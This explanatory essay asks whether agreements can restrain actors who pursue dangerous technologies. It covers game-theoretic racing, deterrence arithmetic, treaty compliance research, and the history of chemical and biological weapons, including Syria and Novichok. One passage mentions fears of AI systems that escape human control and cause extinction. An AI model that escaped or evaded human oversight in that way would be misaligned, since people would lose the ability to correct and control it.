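# Can agreements restrain actors who seek profit or power from dangerous technologies?

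## The argument that some actors will break the rules

In agreements to limit dangerous technologies, states, companies or scientists promise not to build, use or spread something that could do great harm. States have made such agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and on gases that destroy the ozone layer. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators have made them within their own industries, and biologists have made them on gene editing. Since 2023, governments and companies have made several on artificial intelligence, mostly aimed at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

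These agreements differ in legal force. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges the promiser to make or keep. A binding agreement (a treaty, law or contract) creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Both face the old objection that those who stand to gain most from the technology will keep pursuing it while more scrupulous people stop. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) traces this line of thought to Machiavelli, who advised rulers not to keep their word when doing so would harm them.

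### The objection in steps

Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. A dangerous technology promises large gains in profit or power to whoever develops it.
2. An agreement to hold back leaves those gains in place, and may enlarge them for anyone who carries on while rivals stop.
3. Some actors value the gains above the rule and above the harm to others.
4. The other parties will often fail to detect a breach, or fail to punish it.
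5. Some actors will therefore carry on.
6. A few such actors are enough to bring about the harm.

Conclusion: the agreement will not prevent the harm, and it will leave the technology in the hands of the least scrupulous.

The last clause is a much stronger claim. An agreement could make a disaster less likely without guaranteeing that it won't happen. To show that an agreement is worse than nothing, a critic also has to argue that the actors who held back would have made the technology safer, or restrained the others, if they had kept developing it.

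The argument became prominent in debates about AI in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents replied that a pause would push development underground and towards countries with looser rules, and that the least safety-minded researchers would move first. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, focused on detection, arguing that a breach would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Nuclear weapons require uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get and have few other uses, whereas AI development requires data and computing power, which are easy to get and have countless innocent uses. Because AI is dual-use,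 meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses, possession proves little about intent.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) took a different view of computing power in *Taking control*. They argued that large training runs are a natural point of control because the most capable systems need huge quantities of expensive chips, concentrated in a few places. Part of the disagreement is about scale. An inspector is unlikely to pick out a modest AI project among ordinary data centres, but has a better chance of finding the very largest projects, which were the ones the open letter was about.

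Expecting some actors to cheat does not settle whether to abandon agreements or make cheating harder, and people who share that expectation have reached opposite conclusions. Brookings concluded that the United States should not impose a moratorium. The philosopher Tim Juvshik described AI research as a case of free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. He concluded that rules need to be backed by heavy fines, shutdowns and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. Miotti and Wasil wanted an international institution with a cap on computing power, partly because the AI companies' voluntary policies had no enforcement and let a company set its promise aside over a competitor's conduct.

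### Violators, non-parties and parties who leave

The phrase "some will break the rules" covers both violators, who break a rule they have accepted, and actors who break no rule. The second group includes non-parties, which never accepted the rule, and parties that accepted it but later withdrew lawfully under an exit clause.

The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of national territory, facing outward. This one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach. India, Israel and Pakistan, by contrast, had not ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when Chayes and Chayes wrote, so they could not violate it. Either superpower could also have lawfully left their arms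 control agreements at short notice by declaring that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

People arguing about AI often conflate violators, such as developers who go underground during a pause, with non-parties, such as developers in countries with looser rules, who have made no promise to break. Brookings was describing non-parties when it pointed out that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, and so was Juvshik when he warned that China and Japan could continue their own programmes if the United States regulated its own.

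Inspections and penalties apply to violators but not to non-parties, whom the others must persuade, pay or press into joining. Drafters can require a state to give long notice or state its reasons before withdrawing, but a court could not condemn a state that follows the withdrawal clause. Pressure can still overcome a lawful refusal. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory, but the treaty allowed Japan to exempt itself by entering a reservation. Japan accepted the ban after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and there was open talk of refusing Japan's offer to host the next conference.

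### Why both sides race

An actor may agree that a technology is dangerous and develop it anyway. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, gives the simplest explanation. Two actors, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

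If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This can happen even if neither actor is wicked, because an actor who would gladly hold back if the other did, but who fears getting 0, has the same reason to race as one who wants the 5. A promise made beforehand to hold back does not alter this outcome unless it changes the payoffs.

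Repetition can change the outcome. Xinyuan Dai observes that since the mid-1980s the repeated version of this game has largely shaped research on international institutions, which supply information about compliance, meaning behaviour that matches the rule, whatever the reason for it. Suppose each actor holds back until the other races, and from then on races for ever. This is the "grim strategy". Let *d* be the weight an actor puts on the next round relative to the present one, so that at *d* = 0.9 a payoff next round counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff now. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Racing brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when

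3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.5. At 0.5, holding back and racing are each worth 6. At 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and racing is worth 14. Restraint is therefore possible without any outside authority when *d* is at least 0.5, but it is far from certain, because two actors who each expect the other to race will keep racing however patient they are.

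The threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs and on how soon others notice cheating. If the reward for racing alone rises from 5 to 9, *d* must be at least 0.75. If the reward stays at 5 but the racer escapes notice for two rounds instead of one, *d* must be at least 0.71. Verification, which is how others check whether a party is keeping the rule, helps in this model by shortening the time that cheating goes unpunished. The weight *d* also has to reflect the chance that there will be a next round on the same terms. An actor who expects a single breakthrough to settle the contest for good has little reason to care about later retaliation, and this belief makes a race for a decisive weapon so hard to stop.

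Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, worked through a similar model with tariffs. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and value the next period at 0.95 times the current one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a state that cheats faces two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut deeper than about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefit. The exact figure depends on the assumed payoffs, but the more restraint any agreement with this structure requires, the more punishment it needs.

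Punishment is harder to confine to the cheater when an agreement has more parties. If one state in fifty cheats and the other forty-nine respond by resuming the race to develop the technology, they also hurt one another.

### When breaking a rule pays

Enforcement means the costs that others impose on a party found to have broken the rule. Economists, following Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, compare those costs with the gain. For an actor who cares about nothing else, breaking the rule pays when

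gain > chance of detection × penalty.

If an actor can gain $100 million by cheating and the penalty is $500 million, a 10 per cent chance of detection makes the expected penalty $50 million, so cheating is profitable. To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 per cent, or about 17 per cent if the enforcer also takes back the gain. This calculation does not include the damage to others. Downs and colleagues make the same point about treaties. They argue that a punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain, and that whether it is fair to the injured party is a separate matter.

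Detecting violations helps only if it leads to a response. According to Robert Kaufman, whose account Downs and colleagues use, the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars, and domestic politics held back any effective response to those that officials knew of or suspected. If only half of detected violations are punished, the detection rate in the example has to exceed 40 per cent.

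Breaking an agreement can have serious consequences even when no court can impose a penalty. Chayes and Chayes compare two ways in which the Soviet Union might have built a national missile defence. Without the ABM Treaty, the United States would have answered with its own system or some other limited move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction across the board and damaged relations for years. If they are right, signing the treaty itself gave the Soviet Union more to lose by building the system.

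A company cannot pay more in penalties than it owns. If the firm in the example owns only $300 million, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Prison terms for managers may get around this limit on penalties.

Actors who seek power are harder to deter, because success may put them beyond punishment. Let *s* be the chance that the violator becomes too strong to punish before anyone acts. The expected penalty is the chance of detection × (1 − *s*) × the penalty. With the same figures and *s* = 0.5, detection must exceed 40 per cent. With *s* = 0.8, even certain detection produces an expected penalty of $100 million, which only equals the gain. Above 0.8, even certain detection cannot deter the violator, but inspectors can still help by finding the programme earlier, which lowers *s*. Money is also a poor measure of what such actors want. A ruler who believes that a weapon will keep him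 in office, or alive, may be willing to accept any sanction.

### How many violators it takes

Even if deterrence works on most actors, the chance that at least one will break the rules rises with the number of actors. If 20 actors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a rule, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one violation is about 64 per cent. With 5 actors it would be about 23 per cent, and with 100 it would be over 99 per cent.

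Actors often don't decide independently whether to break the rules, though it is convenient to assume they do. Actors who watch one another tend to break rules in clusters, which makes it more likely both that nobody cheats and that several do.

On average, one of the 20 breaks the rule. That is tolerable with an ordinary pollutant, because harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of violators. If 20 equal producers agree to stop and one carries on, the agreement still achieves 95 per cent of the reduction. But a single release of a pathogen able to start a pandemic may be enough to cause one, and the restraint of the other 19 does not make that release any smaller.

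Chayes and Chayes were writing largely about cumulative harms when they argued that scholars had overestimated the free-rider problem. They held that most parties keep complying despite considerable cheating, as long as they gain more than they lose. A treaty may collapse if enough parties defect or if a major power commits an especially flagrant breach, but it can survive lesser violations. They compared treaties with American highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit and the authorities seem content. Tolerating some violations is sensible for tariffs or fishing. But where a single breach can cause disaster, only complete compliance is acceptable, and no treaty in their account guarantees that.

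Where AI fits in this scheme depends on the danger. Juvshik gave the faster spread of false news as an example, and that problem grows with the number of careless developers. Miotti and Wasil feared systems that escape human control and could cause human extinction, and a single developer might be enough to bring that about. Even then, agreements could reduce the risk. If enforcement lowered each actor's chance of cheating from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one violation among 20 actors would fall from 64 to 18 per cent.

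### Whether states keep their promises

All of this assumes that some actors will cheat deliberately. How common such cheating is among states has been disputed since the early 1990s.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assumed that states tend to comply with their agreements. They acknowledged that nobody could prove this with statistics, and asked how one should count Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they gave three reasons for the assumption. First, reweighing the pros and cons of every rule would take governments too much effort, so officials follow the rules by default. Second, states need not sign what does not suit them, and long negotiations fit the text to their interests. Third, officials feel bound by law, which would explain why they negotiate the wording so carefully.

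On this view, states rarely break agreements on purpose. Most apparent lapses come from ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances was signed, only about half of its members had fully met its requirement to report their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries without the technical means to collect the data, so threatening them would have achieved little. Chayes and Chayes recommended clearer rules, technical and financial help, openness about what each state is doing, and persistent argument with those that fall short.

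Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance with treaties was high but denied that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. Similarly, they argued, most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway, so states have little temptation to cheat and there is little need for punishment. They therefore focused on an agreement's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

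Their examples from arms control support the argument well. SALT II, the American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985. The Washington Naval Treaty imposed real limits, but the parties broke them. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Neither ambiguity in the treaty nor inability to comply explains secret breaches of a tonnage limit.

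Both sides cite one of the best-known successes, the control of oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to over thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 negotiators switched to requiring new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which kept ballast water from mixing with oil. Compliance was close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasize that the authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since an inspector has to find that the tanks are missing before anyone can detain the ship.

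The case for enforcement also has weaknesses. Downs and colleagues chose the violations they cite as counterexamples and did not present them as typical. They also concede that several late agreements, including the START treaty's 40 per cent cut in strategic warheads, required large changes without providing for punishment, though they suspect that the collapse of Soviet power was much of the reason. They acknowledge that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more to improve compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

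If states mostly sign treaties that require what they already intend to do, a treaty's good record may be a selection effect, meaning that its members would have complied anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy decline, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the drug's effect. Her test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a state promises not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent, which makes the treaty look powerful.

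But most of the change came before states signed. Among eventual signatories, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years beforehand, and from then on they behaved much like states that had already signed. The Fund encouraged this by usually urging members to sign only after they had lifted most restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model meant to account for unmeasured motives, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain states.

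A treaty offers poor protection against dangerous technologies if it only attracts members who would have followed its rules anyway. Every member could comply while the actors who most want the technology stay outside the treaty, so high compliance does not by itself answer the objection that some actors will break the rules.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that intends to comply signs, and then tries harder to resist later temptation because its reputation is at stake. It may also change its conduct in advance because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the drop in restrictions before signing. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, against 13 points in von Stein's model. Simmons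 and Hopkins found that correcting for selection accounted for only about 4 points of the difference and that other modelling choices explained much of the rest. When they instead compared signatories with similar non-signatories, the effect was close to the original 27 points. These estimates concern a rule about payments that carried no formal penalty and gave no decisive advantage to whoever broke it first.

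## Chemical weapons, from promises to inspections

Poison gas is a harder test of agreements than payments abroad, because an army that uses it first may win a battle. Since 1899 states have tried banning one way of delivering gas, then its use in war, and finally its possession, with inspectors to check compliance.

### The Hague declaration and Ypres

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of July 1899 committed its parties to give up projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars between parties and lapsed when a non-party joined either side. NDU Press (2020) calls these conditions "exit" clauses, although the promise could end without any party giving notice or withdrawing.

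On 22 April 1915 German soldiers near Ypres, in Belgium, opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. According to HistoryNet, the legal argument for the attack was that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, and a cylinder is not a projectile. The declaration also applied only to projectiles whose "sole" object was to spread harmful gas. German gunners had already exploited that word in October 1914 by firing shells that held shrapnel as well as an irritant.

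In public, Germany gave a different defence. The *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), published in the German press that June, accused the French of hypocrisy for condemning a weapon they had used first, and reproduced a French War Ministry memo from February as proof. French troops had used irritants before Ypres, but so had the Germans, who tried chemical shells without effect in October 1914 and again at Bolimów in January 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *gas warfare*. Irritants are also far less lethal than a cloud of chlorine.

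In London a member of Parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. According to Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister who replied conceded that the wording covered only projectiles but said its purpose was obviously to stop the spread of gas by any means. Germany's reading also left out a separate Hague rule against poison and poisoned weapons. The wording probably had little to do with Germany's choice of weapon. According to HistoryNet, Germany already had chlorine and commercial gas tanks and could supply both quickly without disrupting other war production.

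Britain retaliated with chlorine at Loos that September, and the main armies soon turned to gas shells, which the declaration clearly forbade. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped being binding when the United States, which had never accepted it, entered the war in 1917. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people in the war.

### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap in the wording by banning all use of poison gas in war, however an army delivered it. It also banned germ warfare, for which there is still no inspection system. But states could still make and store gas, and the protocol provided for no inspectors or penalties. Many parties, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined with reservations that left them free to use gas against non-parties or against anyone who used it first.

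Italy ratified the protocol in 1928 but broke it in December 1935, when its aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Italian officials claimed a right of reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities against prisoners. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

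Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and nerve agents from 1984. Investigators sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed the attacks in 1984, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name. The Council imposed no sanctions, partly because several powerful governments did not want Iran to win the war. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the town of Halabja and killed thousands of people, most of them Kurdish civilians. Iraq's use of chemical weapons was almost certain to be detected, but this did not deter it because it faced almost no penalty.

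The protocol's best period seems to have been the Second World War, when the armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but never used them on any scale in battle. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the protocol contributed to this restraint. Those who emphasise fear of retaliation point to Japan, which used gas against Chinese forces that could not reply in kind but largely refrained against the Americans, who could. Japan had signed the protocol but, like the United States, had not ratified it, so it did not bind either country in their war with each other. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised not to use gas first and threatened full retaliation against anyone who did. When Churchill asked his military planners in 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate against British civilians.

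The political scientist Richard Price, who gives more weight to the ban, objects that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities. He argues that decades of treaties had marked gas as illegitimate, so using it first required a deliberate decision by top leaders, which bombing did not. Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, emphasises the habits of armies, which regarded gas as a nuisance and had prepared poorly to fight with it. Neither explanation depends on leaders having had moral scruples about gas, and Germany's leaders had none, since they used it to murder people in the camps.

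The breaches favour the first explanation. Ethiopia, China and Iran all lacked a comparable arsenal when their enemies attacked them with gas. The law may have helped by giving both sides in Europe the same clear rule, no gas at all, but attackers broke that rule when the victim could not retaliate.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making, storing and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, unless a state holds it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose and in amounts that fit that purpose. A new poison therefore falls under the ban even if it isn't on the convention's lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, employs the inspectors.

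Within 30 days of becoming a party, a state has to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors check the declaration against what they find, seal the weapons, and watch the state destroy them. The original deadline for destruction was 2007, and it could be extended to 2012.

The harder problem is that a pesticide or plastics factory can use many of the same chemicals as a weapons plant. The convention deals with this dual-use problem by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

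| | What it covers | Limits within a member state | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Agents such as sarin and mustard gas, with almost no peaceful use | At most one tonne in the whole country, for research, medicine or protection | None |
| **Schedule 2** | Chemicals with some commercial use, mostly in modest amounts | Declaration and inspection of plants above set quantities | None since 2000 |
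| **Schedule 3** | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Declaration and inspection of plants above higher quantities | Only if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

Inspectors visit declared industrial plants routinely, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. The OPCW's 2027 budget returns to 241 of these inspections a year, according to the British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, November 2026). About 5,000 sites worldwide are open to inspection, so that is roughly one in twenty each year, although inspectors go more often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

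Routine visits cannot find a plant that a state has left out of its declaration, so the negotiators created the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may cover equipment and documents that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

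No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A government that does so has to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Only the accuser faces these drawbacks, so each member has a reason to free ride by leaving the request to someone else.

If inspectors establish a breach, the members can suspend some of the violator's rights and recommend joint action against it. In grave cases they can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto such a response, even when it or an ally is the violator.

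### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association for the industry, helped negotiators write the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The association, which also ran the industry's safety code, lobbied for ratification even though the treaty opened private factories to foreign inspectors. Its members made little or nothing from chemical weapons and were harmed by being associated with them. By taking part early, they also got rules to protect their trade secrets.

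The trade limits also gave chemical companies a financial reason to support the treaty. If the United States had not joined, American companies would have faced restrictions in some of their best markets as suppliers from a non-party. The association estimated that they could lose $600 million a year in exports. Unlike the profit-seekers in the objection, chemical companies thus had more to gain from the treaty than from the activity it banned.

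This objection was central to the Senate debate in April 1997. Opponents, including the former defence secretaries James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, argued that the treaty would burden honest companies while the most dangerous states stayed out or cheated. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. Fewer of these states stayed out than the opponents expected, since Libya joined in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. But some of those that joined did cheat, as the opponents had predicted.

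### What the treaty removed

Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles totaling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The United States, with nearly 28,000 tonnes, destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Both had missed the 2012 deadline, largely because destroying the agents safely was slow and expensive.

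The treaty was not responsible for all of this. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The selection effect that von Stein found among signatories of the payments rule therefore applies to at least some of the tonnage. The treaty's contribution is clearer in India, which had denied having chemical weapons until it joined and declared about 1,000 tonnes. Inspections also let the American and Russian governments, which had little reason to trust each other, check each other's promises.

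By November 2026 the convention had 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Most of them had no chemical weapons to give up. Israel has signed but not ratified, while Egypt, South Sudan and North Korea have done neither. South Korea's government believes that North Korea has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW inspectors have no right to look for them.

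### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. AP (2026) reported that it joined to ward off airstrikes. The Security Council backed the disarmament plan with a binding resolution. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation removed and destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. Syria gave up a large arsenal within about a year, during a civil war, under a threat of force that came from outside the convention.

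But Syria had not given up everything. From 2014 inspectors recorded 26 gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Chemical attacks also continued, and in 2017 a joint UN-OPCW investigation found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. The following year the OPCW's members got around the veto by giving the organisation its own team to identify attackers.

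In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, disclose the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting and other rights. This was the first such suspension of a member, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), an AP report carried by Naharnet. Bashar al-Assad, who was fighting to stay in power, could easily bear the loss of a vote in The Hague. American, British and French airstrikes in 2018 were a heavier penalty, but those governments acted on their own authority.

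Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW had information on more than 100 locations that might have been involved in the chemical weapons program, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received tens of boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

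That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the old regime had withheld information and tried "unsuccessfully" to mislead inspectors, as quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Inspectors had called the declaration incomplete for years, but the regime still kept the weapons because the inspectors did not know where to look. Libya had followed a similar course. It joined the convention under Muammar Gaddafi, and a new government revealed a further stock of mustard gas only after he fell in 2011.

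Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame for the Syrian finds and said that the organization had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's new rulers have an interest in blaming their predecessors, but the evidence does not depend on their word alone, since OPCW teams inspected the sites and sent samples to independent laboratories.

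In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions Syria had destroyed under supervision since 2014 (United Nations, 2026, *The situation in the Middle East*). The American delegate described the bombs as empty, so destroying them did not eliminate any chemical agent.

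In early November, an OPCW team identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Landmines, damaged sites and missing records slow the search, and Syria's delegate told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had at times stopped it.

### Novichok and the limits of inspection

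Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with Skripal, died that July after exposure to the same poison, which the attackers had left in a perfume bottle. Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025) records that a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russian military intelligence officers had carried out the attack and that President Putin had authorised it. Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes* reported that the inquiry also found that the poison came from Russia. Russia denies any involvement.

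Novichok agents were not on any schedule in 2018, so routine declarations did not cover them, although using one as a weapon already broke the convention. Members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, but listing has a limited effect. The convention is much better at preventing gas warfare than assassinations, because inspectors look for factories and stockpiles, and a government can hide enough poison for an assassination in a single laboratory.

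Britain did not ask for a challenge inspection. It expelled Russian diplomats, as did more than 20 allied governments, and in 2023 the OPCW's members declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. In a statement of November 2026, Britain also accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent in 2020, and of very probably killing him in 2024 with another poison, epibatidine. It also accused Russian forces of using riot control agents such as tear gas in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Britain bases the accusation about Ukraine on a Ukrainian national report whose methodology the OPCW has endorsed, and it wants the OPCW to identify those responsible independently.

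### Aum Shinrikyo and domestic law

A treaty binds states, but some of those who want chemical weapons are not states. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that expected the end of the world, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had recruited trained chemists and made the sarin itself. It had killed seven people with sarin in the town of Matsumoto the year before.

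Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not yet ratified it, and the convention was not in force anywhere. Even if it had been, OPCW inspectors would have had no routine reason to visit a religious compound. Finding the laboratory was a job for the police, who had detected chemical traces near the sect's buildings months earlier. But producing sarin was not a crime under Japanese law, and officers were wary of appearing to persecute a religious group. They were preparing to raid the compound when the sect attacked.

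To fill this gap, the convention requires each member to forbid its own citizens, and anyone on its territory, to do what the treaty forbids governments to do. Killing people with gas was already murder in Japan, but in April 1995 its parliament also banned making or possessing the gas, which lets the police act before anyone uses it. Such laws work only where a government controls the territory and has the police to enforce them. The Islamic State group, which the OPCW found to have used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, held land that no government controlled or could police.

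## Biological weapons, a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans germ weapons as completely as the later Chemical Weapons Convention bans poison gas, but it has no inspectors. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 states parties. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it belonged to the treaty.

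### What the treaty forbids

Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, or weapons for delivering them. States that already had such weapons got nine months to destroy them.

As with chemicals, the ban depends on purpose, not on a list. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the treaty's meetings in Geneva, points out that the ban therefore covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But an inspector cannot see a purpose, because a laboratory may lawfully grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine using the same equipment that another would use to grow it for a weapon.

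Politics also kept inspections out of the treaty. In 1968, Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones because a biological ban looked easier to get. The Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States did not insist on inspections because it had already given up its own biological weapons and its officials doubted that anyone could use them effectively in war.

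A treaty member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation. All treaty members have promised to cooperate with such investigations, but any permanent member of the Council can veto one. No state filed such a complaint until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the Council's other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so Russia's would have failed even without the vetoes.

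The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack without the Security Council's approval, as he did when Iraq used gas in the 1980s. He cannot use this power to investigate secret weapons production.

### The United States gave up its weapons first

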